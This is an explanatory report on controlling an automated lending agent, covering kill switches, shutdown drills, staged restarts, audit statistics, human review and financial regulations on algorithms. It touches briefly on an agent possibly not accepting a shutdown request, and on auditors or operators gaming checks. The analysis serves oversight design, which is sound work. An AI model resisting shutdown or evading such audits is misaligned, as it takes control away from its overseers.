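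Some research uses "external" more loosely. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), an external kill switch acts through web pages or other material that the agent reads, so it still relies on the agent accepting the correction.

Asking the agent to stop is still useful when there is time. After a failed audit, the lender could ask the agent to finish its current file, then cut off its access after five minutes, whatever it replies. If a payout limit triggers the shutdown, the lender should cut off access first.

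### Testing the switch

A shutdown plan can have faults that nobody notices by reading it, so the lender should rehearse it. The PRA expects trading firms to test their kill switches periodically, including how fast they work. The European Commission requires a yearly test of the wider plans for dealing with disruptions, and periodic checks that the right staff can reach each other in an emergency, even outside trading hours.

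In a full drill, the lender would stop the agent during a quiet hour and record:

- the time from the order to stop until the last payment or letter leaves
- the number of applications left in the wrong state
- the time until staff or the simpler model begin working through the queue
- whether the agent stays off until an authorised person restarts it

The first few drills should have a known date, so that mistakes do little damage. Some later drills should come without warning and at awkward times, such as a Sunday evening, because a real fault might do the same.

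A few successful drills are weak evidence that the switch is reliable. A switch that fails one time in ten would still pass four quarterly drills in a row 66 percent of the time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 10 percent would take 29 successes in a row, or more than seven years of quarterly drills. The lender should therefore test the main parts much more often. For example, it could send the bank a harmless test payment with an expired permit every day and check that the bank rejects it. Daily tests would reach 29 successes in a month, though they would show only that this part works.

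Drills carry risks too. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, and one trading desk accidentally kept using the data when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Every drill should end with a check that the test data is gone and the normal settings are back.

### Conditions for a restart

During a shutdown, the operator loses business every day and will want to restart as soon as it has a plausible explanation. Before anyone authorises a restart, the operator should show what caused the failures and that the repair works.

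Finding the cause means looking beyond the particular mistake. After the test-data accident, Knight added a check of the test data and changed the controls on the system involved. According to the SEC, it didn't consider whether its systems could send other kinds of mistaken orders, and ten months later one of them did. As part of its settlement, Knight agreed to pay for an independent review of how it developed software, limited its trading and responded to incidents. If the lending agent failed because of a bad income feed, the operator should check whether it would notice a bad feed of debts or addresses.

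The lender should test an earlier version of the agent as carefully as a new one before going back to it, because the earlier version may not be safe to use. Knight's staff did something similar when they removed the new software, and the old code then processed the new orders incorrectly.

To verify the repair, the auditor should first have the agent rerun the files it got wrong. That isn't enough, because a developer can fix those particular cases without fixing the cause. The auditor should also give the agent around 600 new applications and check its answers before they take effect. With that many, an agent with a 4 percent error rate has only about a 10 percent chance of passing. Reading the new applications takes 300 hours, or about a week for eight people.

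The agent can then return in stages. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the EU regulation on algorithmic trading, requires firms to set limits on a new algorithm's orders, positions and trading venues before they use it. Firms in the FCA's review started with small pilot trades and examined them closely. The lender could use a schedule like this one:

| Stage | Applications a day | Checks | Condition for moving on |
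|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 200, with no effect on applicants | The auditor reads every file for three days | The agent passes the 600-file test |
| Small loans | 200, for loans up to $5,000 | Staff approve every decision | Two weeks without a critical failure |
| Half volume | 1,000 | Weekly 300-file audits on random dates | Five passes in a row |
| Full volume | 2,000 | Normal audits | |

Limiting the volume and auditing more often both reduce the damage if the repair hasn't worked. At half volume, an agent with a 4 percent error rate makes 20 extra errors a day. With weekly audits, it takes about 11 days on average to fail one, and by then it has made around 210 extra errors. If it had returned straight to full volume with monthly audits, it would have made more than 1,800 by its first failed audit.

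A failed audit during the restart shouldn't automatically trigger another shutdown, because a sound agent has about a 19 percent chance of failing at least one of its first five weekly audits. The lender could send the agent back one stage after a first failure and stop it again after a second. A critical failure should stop it immediately at any stage.

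## Deciding where people stay in the loop

Most of an audit regime can run on random draws and failure counts, but people still have to make some of the judgements. At the lender, they could approve each decision, watch the agent live, rule on an audit failure that the operator disputes, or authorise a shutdown or restart. Depending on the task, they would have between seconds and weeks to act.

| Where people judge | Time available | What they need | Typical failure |
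|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each decision | About five minutes | The application, the credit report and the credit policy | They accept the agent's answer unread, or overturn sound ones |
| Watching live | Seconds to minutes | Running totals, alarms and a stop button | Their attention fades, or the alarms outnumber them |
| Ruling on a disputed audit failure | Days | The disputed files, the standard and the auditor's notes | They hear only the operator's side |
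| Authorising a shutdown or restart | Hours for a shutdown, days or weeks for a restart | The audit record, the cost of stopping and the test results | They stop the agent too late or restart it too early |

### Approving every decision

By the earlier estimate, reading all 2,000 daily applications at five minutes each would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 full-time loan officers. A lender with five spare officers has 40 hours a day, or 72 seconds per application, which is enough time to read the agent's summary but not the payslips behind it. The Bank of England also considers it unrealistic for people to approve every action an agent takes.

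Even 21 officers might not improve the results. Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that officers catch, and *w* the share of its sound decisions that they wrongly overturn. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

Suppose officers catch half the agent's errors and wrongly overturn 1 percent of its sound decisions. If the agent's error rate is 4 percent, the officers correct 40 of its 80 daily errors and add about 19 of their own. If the rate is 2 percent, they correct 20 and add almost 20, so the lender pays for 167 hours of work that barely reduces the number of errors.

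Officers achieve more when they read only the files where errors are common. The monitor in an earlier example flagged 126 decisions a day, of which 28 were wrong. Reading all 126 takes 10.5 hours, and at the same rates officers would correct 14 errors and introduce one. The lender would first have to check that the monitor is that accurate on loans.

The lender could also choose files for review by rule, such as every application with conflicting income records. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied consumer lending, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. The agent shouldn't be the only judge of which cases are ambiguous. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), warns that automated systems often can't identify the cases they're unable to handle. Refused applicants could also ask for a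 review, but many won't know that they can.

### How well people check machines

Laws often require human oversight without evidence that it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, some require that officials can overrule it, and some demand "meaningful" oversight. Green concludes from earlier research that people can't reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies call for.

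People can make mistakes both by accepting an automated system's output and by overruling it. Police in London believed matches from a live facial recognition system three times as often as the matches were correct. US judges often overruled algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. However, staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

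Green's criticism applies to people who judge individual decisions as the algorithm makes them, not to auditors who have half an hour to read each file afterwards. He himself proposes moving oversight from individuals to institutions, with agencies required to show that an algorithm and any human check on it work before using them.

The most relevant experiment for a lender comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire. The applicants were 528 real people who had played a small lending game and done an arithmetic task. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their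 chosen applicants had performed.

A third of the professionals decided without AI. The others saw grades from one of two AI systems, a "fair" one that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had.

Participants followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women over men. The fair system removed that preference, and the discriminatory system reversed it. But participants didn't follow either system closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

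Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without examining it. Either way, the result is bad for a lender, because the reviewers ignored much of the good advice and their choices still reflected some of the discrimination. However, the stakes were only a few euros, and choosing between two applicants differs from approving a finished decision.

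Research on automation bias has produced mixed results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The three that gave experts a realistic version of their own work found much weaker evidence, and all four studies that found no bias had also used experts on suitable tasks. But experts can show the bias too. In an experiment that EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of their experience.

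The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A lender therefore has to measure its own officers' catch rate rather than take a figure from a study.

### Conditions for useful review

EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Applied to a loan officer, they are:

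- **Means to intervene.** The officer can hold a payment or a letter before it goes out.
- **Information.** The officer sees the application and the credit report as well as the agent's summary.
- **Authority.** The officer can overrule the agent without fearing the consequences. In Poland, some job-centre managers discouraged or banned staff from overriding a system that sorted job seekers into categories.
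- **Suitable intentions.** The officer is trying to get the decision right. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent out automated welfare debt notices, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of notices they processed, and many approved them without a proper review.

The last condition is hard to meet at a lender. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre experiment, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. A loan officer whose bonus depends on loan volume will probably check refusals more closely than risky approvals.

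How often officers agree with the agent is weak evidence of whether they are checking it. An external audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. A rate that high can come from rubber-stamping, but a perfect reviewer of a lending agent with a 4 percent error rate would also agree with it 96 percent of the time. Some regulators' guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the machine too often. Under such a rule, an officer could look diligent by overturning sound decisions.

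A better test is to record the officer's own decision before showing them the agent's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, describes a measure of this kind, which counts how often pathologists abandon a correct first judgement for the machine's wrong answer. Recording a first judgement also makes the officer read the file, but this takes longer than 72 seconds.

The lender can also plant wrong decisions among the real ones. Airport X-ray scanners do this with fake images of weapons, which appear at unpredictable intervals, and screeners learn at once whether they missed one. An officer who reads 96 files a day could get two planted errors, built from old applications so that no customer suffers. After 20 working days, an officer who has caught 20 of the 40 has a true catch rate between about 35 and 65 percent, which is precise enough to distinguish a careful reader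 from someone who clicks "approve" without reading.

In a later checklist, EDPS (2026) advises matching oversight to risk, with more formal and fail-safe processes where a decision could seriously affect someone's rights. The lender might require an officer's approval for its largest loans and use lighter checks on the rest.

### Watching the agent live

Over an eight-hour day, the lending agent makes a decision every 14 seconds, so a person on the loop can't read the files. People also struggle to keep paying attention to a system that rarely fails. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was watching a television show on her phone.

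A person can still watch totals, such as the hourly approval rate. Suppose the agent normally approves 70 percent of applications and handles 250 an hour. Chance will rarely move the hourly approval rate by more than about nine percentage points. If a bad update makes the agent wrongly refuse an extra fifth of all applicants, the rate drops to 50 percent and the fault is obvious within an hour. If the error rate rises from 2 to 4 percent, the approval rate falls by two points at most. A drop that small takes more than two days of decisions to stand out from chance, even if the mix of applicants stays the same.

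Software can make this comparison better than a tired employee. The employee is more useful for working out what caused an alarm, such as whether approvals fell because of a fault or because a public holiday changed who applied. If there are too many alarms to investigate, the lender should fix the alarms before blaming the employee for missing one.

### The case for automatic shutdown

If the lender stops the agent on the day of its last permitted failure, applications immediately pile up, the lender loses business and managers have to explain why. The harm from letting it continue falls mostly on applicants who never learn that the agent wrongly refused them. Waiting for one more audit will therefore seem reasonable, both then and a month later.

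With an automatic rule, the oversight body commits itself before it knows which operator will suffer or how loudly that operator will complain. Banking supervisors usually have more discretion, and their long record shows what can happen without such a commitment. Economists call it forbearance when a supervisor lets a troubled bank continue.

*When time is not on our side* (Cole and White, 2017) compares the dates on which 433 US banks were closed between 2007 and 2014 with the dates on which a stricter regime would have closed them. The delays could have cost as much as $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the estimated $49.8 billion cost of the closures. This figure depends on the hypothetical regime used for the comparison.

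A natural experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Before the 2008 financial crisis, state and federal examiners took turns inspecting some US banks, and the federal ones were stricter. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) compares banks that happened to be due a federal examiner early in the crisis with similar banks that were due a state one. Strict supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 3.4 percent.

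Correia and colleagues found that, among banks that failed, strict supervision brought closure forward by 432 days, compared with an average time to failure of 962 days. The deposit insurance fund's average loss was 22 percent of a bank's assets, and strict supervision reduced it by an estimated 9.2 percentage points, though that estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be close to zero. But loan growth from 2008 to 2013 was 5.8 percentage points lower at strictly supervised banks.

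Bank supervisors have been slow to act in more than one crisis. The Federal Reserve raised concerns about Silicon Valley Bank in August 2021 but didn't begin enforcement for another year, and it hadn't finished when the bank failed in March 2023. The FDIC raised concerns about Signature Bank in 2022 but didn't begin enforcement until the day before the bank failed, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) gives an estimated cost of $22.5 billion for the two failures. According to GAO, the Federal Reserve's procedures for moving from a concern to enforcement were often unclear, which may have added to the delay.

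Supervisors also hesitate more when many firms are in trouble. Brown and Dinç (2011), in *Too Many to Fail?*, studied bank failures in 21 emerging markets and found that governments were less likely to close a failing bank when the whole banking system was weak. A regulator could hesitate in the same way if dozens of lenders rented the same model and it went wrong at all of them at once.

The comparison with banks is limited because closing a bank is permanent, while a lender can restart its agent within weeks. A mistaken shutdown of an agent therefore does less harm, so supervisors have less reason to hesitate and automatic shutdown is easier to justify. But these studies compare strict supervisors with lenient ones, or early closures with late ones, and none tests an automatic rule for software.

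### What an automatic rule gets wrong

The simplest objection to the rule is that it will sometimes stop a sound agent, especially when false failures cluster. A person who checked the files might notice that the same reviewer had misread the credit policy three times.

A rule also can't respond to anything it doesn't measure. US law has had something close to an automatic rule for banks since 1991. Under Prompt Corrective Action, supervisors must take certain steps when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Only about a quarter of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had been subject to these steps first, possibly because the triggers are hard to meet. Silicon Valley Bank's problems came from rising interest rates and a reliance on uninsured deposits. GAO had recommended in 2011 that regulators consider triggers other than capital, according to the ABA Banking Journal.

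People can also show forbearance when they take the measurement, rather than when they decide on a shutdown. Correia and colleagues find that banks often revise their accounts after an examination, and that these revisions can explain up to half the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years. A lenient examiner can therefore keep a bank above a capital limit without explicitly deciding to spare it. The lending agent's auditor could do the same by finding ten errors instead of eleven.

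A regulator that oversees many lenders can check for this. If an agent has a 4 percent error rate, a sample of 300 files should contain 11 errors slightly more often than 10. Even with a sound agent, 11 should occur about half as often as 10. If auditors often report 10 errors but almost never 11, some auditors are probably sparing lenders.

The third problem is responsibility. Green argues that human oversight can shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to front-line staff with little power over it. An automatic rule could leave nobody to blame, since the auditor only counted errors and the computer only cut off payments. Someone senior at the oversight body should therefore sign the rule, including the error limit and the number of failures that triggers a shutdown, and answer for the results.

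These objections support giving people limited discretion. People should always be able to stop the agent earlier than the rule would, because no rule can cover every danger. Their power to postpone a shutdown should be more limited. The oversight body could allow one postponement of up to two days, with written reasons, for an emergency such as the failure of the backup system. At a 4 percent error rate, the agent would make about 80 more errors in those two days.

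### Automatic shutdown with a human restart

Ways of keeping people in the loop differ mainly in what happens when nobody acts. The usual compromise is to make the shutdown automatic and have a named person authorise the restart. The UK's bank supervisor expects something similar of trading firms.

| Arrangement | If nobody acts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| People decide both | The agent keeps running | It stops too late |
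| Automatic shutdown, human restart | The agent stays off | It restarts too early, or stays off for no good reason |
| Automatic shutdown and restart | The agent comes back when a timer runs out | The same fault comes back with it |

The compromise makes the operator bear the consequences of delay. While its agent is still running, an operator benefits from every extra meeting about whether the failures were serious, but after the shutdown it has to produce evidence to get the agent back.

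The temptation to go easy now arises at the restart, where giving in can do more damage than at the shutdown. Suppose the named person accepts a plausible explanation without testing the repair, and the agent returns at full volume with its failure count at zero. If it takes three failures in a row to trigger a shutdown, an agent with a 4 percent error rate would make about 9,000 extra errors on average before the next one. Shutting it down a month late would have added only about 1,200. The compromise therefore works only if the person can't waive the 600-file test and the staged return set out in the previous section.

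A person who expects blame for a bad restart, but none for a long queue, has an incentive to make the opposite mistake and keep a sound agent switched off. The oversight body could require a decision within five working days of receiving the test results, with written reasons either way, and promise not to punish anyone who followed the agreed tests but was unlucky.

The named person also has to meet EDPS's four conditions. A head of lending knows the business but has the wrong incentives, so someone at the oversight body is better suited to the job. EDPS also describes having two people decide before they see each other's answers, which reduces the chance that one persuades the other to overlook a problem. This check takes little extra time when restarts are rare.

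### When the operator disputes a failure

An operator will dispute any failed audit that could get its agent shut down, and will sometimes be right. Reviewers who didn't work on the audit should hear the appeal and decide only whether the files broke the standard. An operator that thinks a 2 percent error limit is too strict should argue that before the first audit. A court should decide any claim, like the one Supreme Beef won, that the regulator has no legal power to order a shutdown.

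An appeal can weaken the audit because the operator will challenge only the files that count against it. Suppose reviewers mistakenly clear one true error in five. An agent with a 4 percent error rate then appears to have a rate of 3.2 percent, and it fails 37 percent of its audits instead of 66 percent. It would take an average of about two and a half years to fail three in a row, instead of seven and a half months.

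The reviewers can guard against this by also reading some files that the auditor passed. If the operator disputes 12 files, the reviewers could mix in 24 that the auditor marked as sound, without labels. At half an hour each, the 36 files take one reviewer 18 hours. If several of the 24 contain errors, the reviewers should reread the whole sample, and the operator may end up with a higher error count than it started with. That risk should also discourage operators from appealing only to gain time.

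Reviewers will sometimes disagree with the auditor or each other, and they should write down why. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, has a similar practice. According to GAO, it makes enforcement decisions collaboratively and documents disagreements between examiners and supervisors. GAO also found that the agency generally follows its own procedures for moving from a concern to enforcement.

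Whether an agent should run during an appeal depends on how likely it is to be faulty. Suppose one agent in 100 is faulty, with a 4 percent error rate, and the rest have a 2 percent error rate. An agent that fails one audit has only a 14 percent chance of being faulty, but one that fails three out of three independent audits has a 98 percent chance. The agent should therefore keep running, with more frequent audits, while the operator appeals a first or second failure, and stop while the operator appeals a third.

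The 98 percent figure depends heavily on the audits being independent. If false failures cluster as in the earlier example, the chance that the agent is faulty after three failures in a row is only 22 percent. The reviewers should start by checking whether all three failures had the same cause, such as a misread policy.

Even at a 22 percent chance of a fault, stopping can be the better choice. The faulty agent in the earlier example did $20,000 of extra damage a day, so leaving this one running has an expected damage of about $4,400 a day. A full stop that delays 1,520 applicants a day does less harm only if each delay costs under about $3. If the lender has a tested backup scorecard that clears most of the queue, a stop delays far fewer people, and the lender can wait for the result with less harm.

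A five-day deadline limits the harm from a wrongful stop. If the reviewers miss it, the agent could return at half volume, with staff reading every refusal until the reviewers decide. That means 300 refusals a day, or 25 hours of work, which five officers can manage. If the operator wins, the oversight body should cancel the failure and let the agent return to full volume without the staged restart, provided nobody has changed the agent since the stop.

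## What financial rules require

None of the main rules on automated trading and lending in the EU, the US and India requires audits on random dates or a shutdown after a set number of consecutive failed audits. Most require one or two parts of such a regime, usually a yearly review or a way to stop the software quickly. The closest match is an Indian rule for stockbrokers, under which a single bad audit can take trading software out of use.

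### Trading algorithms in the EU

The kill switch and the five-second alerts described earlier come from the European Commission's rules for trading firms, which the UK kept when it left the EU. The rules also require every firm to review itself once a year. The firm's risk managers examine its algorithms, its governance and its plans for disruption, then write a validation report. Internal auditors check the report, senior managers approve it, and the firm has to fix any deficiency identified in it. The rules set no further consequence for a deficiency, even one found two years in a row.

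A yearly self-review would be a poor substitute for audits of the lending agent. The operator would conduct the review and know its date in advance. On average, six months would pass between an accidental fault and the next review, and in that time an agent with a 4 percent error rate would make about 7,300 more errors than the standard allows. Trading firms don't depend on the yearly review to catch such faults, because the same rules require controls that run all day.

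One of these controls resembles a failure count. A firm must limit how many times a trading strategy can execute repeatedly. At the limit, the system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. The control counts all repeated executions, not just faulty ones, and each firm chooses its own limit. A limit of 10,000 executions would have stopped Knight Capital's faulty router within seven seconds at its average speed of about 1,500 trades a second.

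The trader in charge and a risk-control team that doesn't report to the trader must also watch the algorithms whenever the firm is sending orders. Compliance staff need either access to the kill switch or constant contact with someone who has it. If a control blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, the firm can override the block only for that trade and only in exceptional circumstances. Risk managers must check the order first, and a designated person must authorise it. The lender could use the same procedure for a payout above its limit.

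In February, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued a non-binding briefing, which includes a section on AI, to help national supervisors apply these rules consistently. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, supervisors should assess how a firm's yearly review deals with its use of AI, and the firm should be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions.

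Firms should also watch for small changes that add up to a large one that nobody has tested. If ten updates to the lending agent each raise its error rate by 0.2 percentage points, the rate goes from 2 to 4 percent, even though no single update looks alarming. The operator would notice sooner if it compared each new version with the last one that passed a full test, instead of with the version just before it.

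ESMA's briefing also covers hard blocks, which stop an order outright, and soft blocks, which a user can override. It draws on a review that followed a sudden fall in Nordic share prices in May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London had meant to sell $58 million of shares but created a basket worth $444 billion. The FCA, which fined Citigroup in 2024, found that the bank's controls had blocked part of the basket but let the trader dismiss a pop-up warning about the rest. The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order.

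### The US market access rule

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that send orders to an exchange for themselves or for customers. A broker must have automatic controls that reject orders above a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. A similar duplicate check would have stopped the lender in the earlier example from paying every loan twice.

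The broker must manage these controls itself and generally can't leave them to the customer whose orders they restrict. The EU has a similar rule for firms that let clients trade through their systems. A lender that rents its agent from a developer should likewise make sure the developer can't change the payout limits.

At least once a year, the broker must review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The certification makes the chief executive responsible for the controls. Knight was the first firm the SEC charged under the rule. The rule doesn't use the term "kill switch", and it has no provision for random audits or repeated failures.

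### Market-wide halts

US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. The current ones depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has fallen since the previous day's close.

| Fall in the index | If the index closed at 6,000 the day before | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | All share trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
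| 13% | 5,220 | The same again |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The 7 percent limit triggered four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

A public threshold can change how people trade. China introduced a similar system on January 4, 2016, with a 15-minute halt after a 5 percent fall and a full stop at 7 percent. The market hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, when it was open for less than half an hour. Traders who expected a halt apparently rushed to sell before it came. The authorities then suspended the system, saying it had done more harm than good.

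These halts don't test whether any algorithm is faulty, and a single firm can lose hundreds of millions of dollars while the index hardly moves.

Central bankers are now considering whether AI calls for something more specific. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raises the possibility of guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She is concerned that many agents might respond to the same trigger in the same way and make a fall worse. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent lead to herding. Breeden raises the guardrails as a question for this research and doesn't propose a threshold.

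Such a halt would be harder to design than the existing ones. Anyone can see that an index has fallen 7 percent, but somebody would have to work out, within minutes, that faulty AI was the cause. To stop only the faulty agents, the exchange would also need to know which orders came from them.

### India's rules on retail algorithms

In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the markets regulator, issued a circular that makes the trading algorithms used by retail customers identifiable. The exchange gives each algorithm an identifier, and the broker attaches it to every order. The exchange can then use a kill switch on one algorithm without stopping the broker's other customers.

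Brokers are responsible for the algorithms they offer, including those that outside developers supply. Customers who write their own algorithms need to register them only if they place more than ten orders a second, a threshold the exchanges set. The provider of a "black box" algorithm, whose logic the customer can't see, must register as a research analyst and register the algorithm again if its logic changes. After several delays, the rules took full effect in April 2026.

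SEBI guidelines from 2013 link audits to a shutdown. Brokers that offer algorithmic trading must have their systems audited every six months. If the auditor finds serious deficiencies, or the broker doesn't correct problems satisfactorily, the exchange must bar the software until the broker has fixed it and submitted a satisfactory new audit. SEBI has revised its rules for brokers several times since, so the current wording may differ.

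For serious deficiencies, this is a shutdown rule with *k* set to one and a condition for restarting. If the lender applied such a rule to its 300-file audit, it would wrongly shut down a sound agent about once every 12 years. It would stop an agent with a 4 percent error rate after about six months on average, slightly sooner than with monthly audits and three failures in a row. But the Indian audits come at regular intervals, so an operator can prepare for them. They also examine the trading system and its controls, whereas the lender's auditor counts errors in a random sample. Whether a system is shut down therefore depends heavily on what the Indian auditor considers serious.

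### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Linklaters notes that the Act does not class AI-based trading this way. The lending agent will therefore have many duties under the Act, while a trading agent has few, although it faces detailed rules outside the Act on kill switches and live monitoring.

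The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it properly. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override its decisions and stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act doesn't require them to approve each loan, so a person on the loop may be enough.

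After launch, the developer must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. The lender must monitor it too, although a bank can meet this duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to it under financial law. A lender that builds its own agent has both sets of duties. If it has reason to think the agent endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the authorities.

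This duty to suspend is triggered by failure, but the Act doesn't say how many errors or failed audits are enough. The lender decides, and if the previous section's argument for automatic rules is right, it will be tempted to wait. An audit regime could make the duty more precise if the lender stated in its procedures that a third failed audit is reason to suspend. The lender then couldn't easily claim afterwards that it had seen no cause for concern.

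These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a European lender's main obligations on automated decisions come from data protection law.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the applicant's explicit consent. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a person to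 intervene.

The right works through individual complaints. The lending agent refuses 600 applicants a day. If one in ten asked for a review and each review took half an hour, the lender would need about four full-time loan officers, compared with 21 to approve every decision. But the reviews would catch only the errors that applicants suspect.

Having an employee sign off the agent's decisions became a riskier way for a lender to avoid Article 22 in December 2023, when the EU's highest court ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a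 low score almost always led to a refusal. If the score had not counted as a decision, the applicant would have had little protection, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it and the bank wouldn't have known how it worked.

The judgment concerned a score passed from one firm to another, but the same reasoning could apply inside a lender. If officers have 72 seconds per application and nearly always accept the agent's answer, a court may well conclude that the agent is making the decision. Under official EU guidance on Article 22, human involvement must already be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The evidence in the previous section suggests that meaningful involvement is hard to achieve.

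Article 22 does not specify how often a lender should test the agent or when to switch it off. A lender could comply by handling appeals well, even if its agent wrongly refuses thousands of people who never appeal.

### US bank guidance leaves out AI agents

In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) jointly replaced their guidance on models with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI models, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance still covers conventional statistical models and other kinds of AI.

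The guidance therefore covers the lending agent if a conventional credit-scoring model makes the decisions, but not if a language model reads the application and decides. Many agents will combine the two, with a language model collecting the documents and a conventional model calculating the score. The guidance would then cover the score but not the document-collection step, where the language model might misread a payslip and pass the wrong income to the scoring model. The footnote leaves banks to choose suitable controls for whatever the guidance omits.

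Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism simply for not following it. It is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The 2011 guidance it replaced called for a review of each model at least once a year, but the new text lets the timing and frequency of validation vary with the model and its purpose. It recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get changes made. If a model performs badly, the bank may adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it, but the guidance sets no point at which the bank must stop using it.

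The regulators also withdrew a 1997 OCC bulletin on how examiners should assess credit-scoring models, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports. They promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future", according to Davis Polk's *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies revised model risk*. Lending laws still apply. For example, a bank must give a refused applicant accurate reasons, whatever kind of software made the decision.

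British banks appear to have the opposite problem. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of the forum, which the Bank runs with the FCA, said that firms often class generative AI as high-risk under the UK's model risk principles, which can make it hard to keep controls proportionate. The minutes record this as the members' view, not official policy.

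### How far finance uses agents

Regulators are writing about AI agents before most financial firms trust them with important decisions. Breeden reports that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she warns that this could change quickly. Most algorithms that place orders on exchanges today are therefore probably more conventional programs. In retail payments, agents mostly recommend a purchase and leave the customer to make it.

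Surveys give higher figures because they count any kind of use. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 52 percent of financial-sector respondents said they were actively using agents, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. That total appears to combine 29 percent that were piloting agents and 23 percent that had gone further. The uses include fraud detection, customer service and back-office work.

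Lenders use AI to score applicants, but often with older techniques such as decision trees. The Financial Stability Board is the international body that coordinates financial regulators. Its draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes banks as more cautious about using AI for core financial decisions than for internal operations. One bank in the guidance's case studies postponed a machine-learning model after poor test results and kept its existing non-AI model.

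The lending agent in the worked example is therefore unusual if a language model makes its decisions, but lenders have used conventional scorecards to automate loan decisions for decades. An audit that counts errors works the same way for both kinds of system.

### Proposals for controlling agents

The Financial Stability Board's draft, published on June 10, 2026, describes several forms of human oversight and lets firms choose among them. A person might approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, or step in only when the system reports low confidence. A kill switch might shut an agent down completely or gradually hand its work back to people. Customers might be able to appeal a loan refusal.

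For agents that move money, the draft suggests requiring one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value. It also suggests giving each agent its own identifier, investigating employees who approve everything an agent recommends, and having staff who didn't design an agent monitor it after launch.

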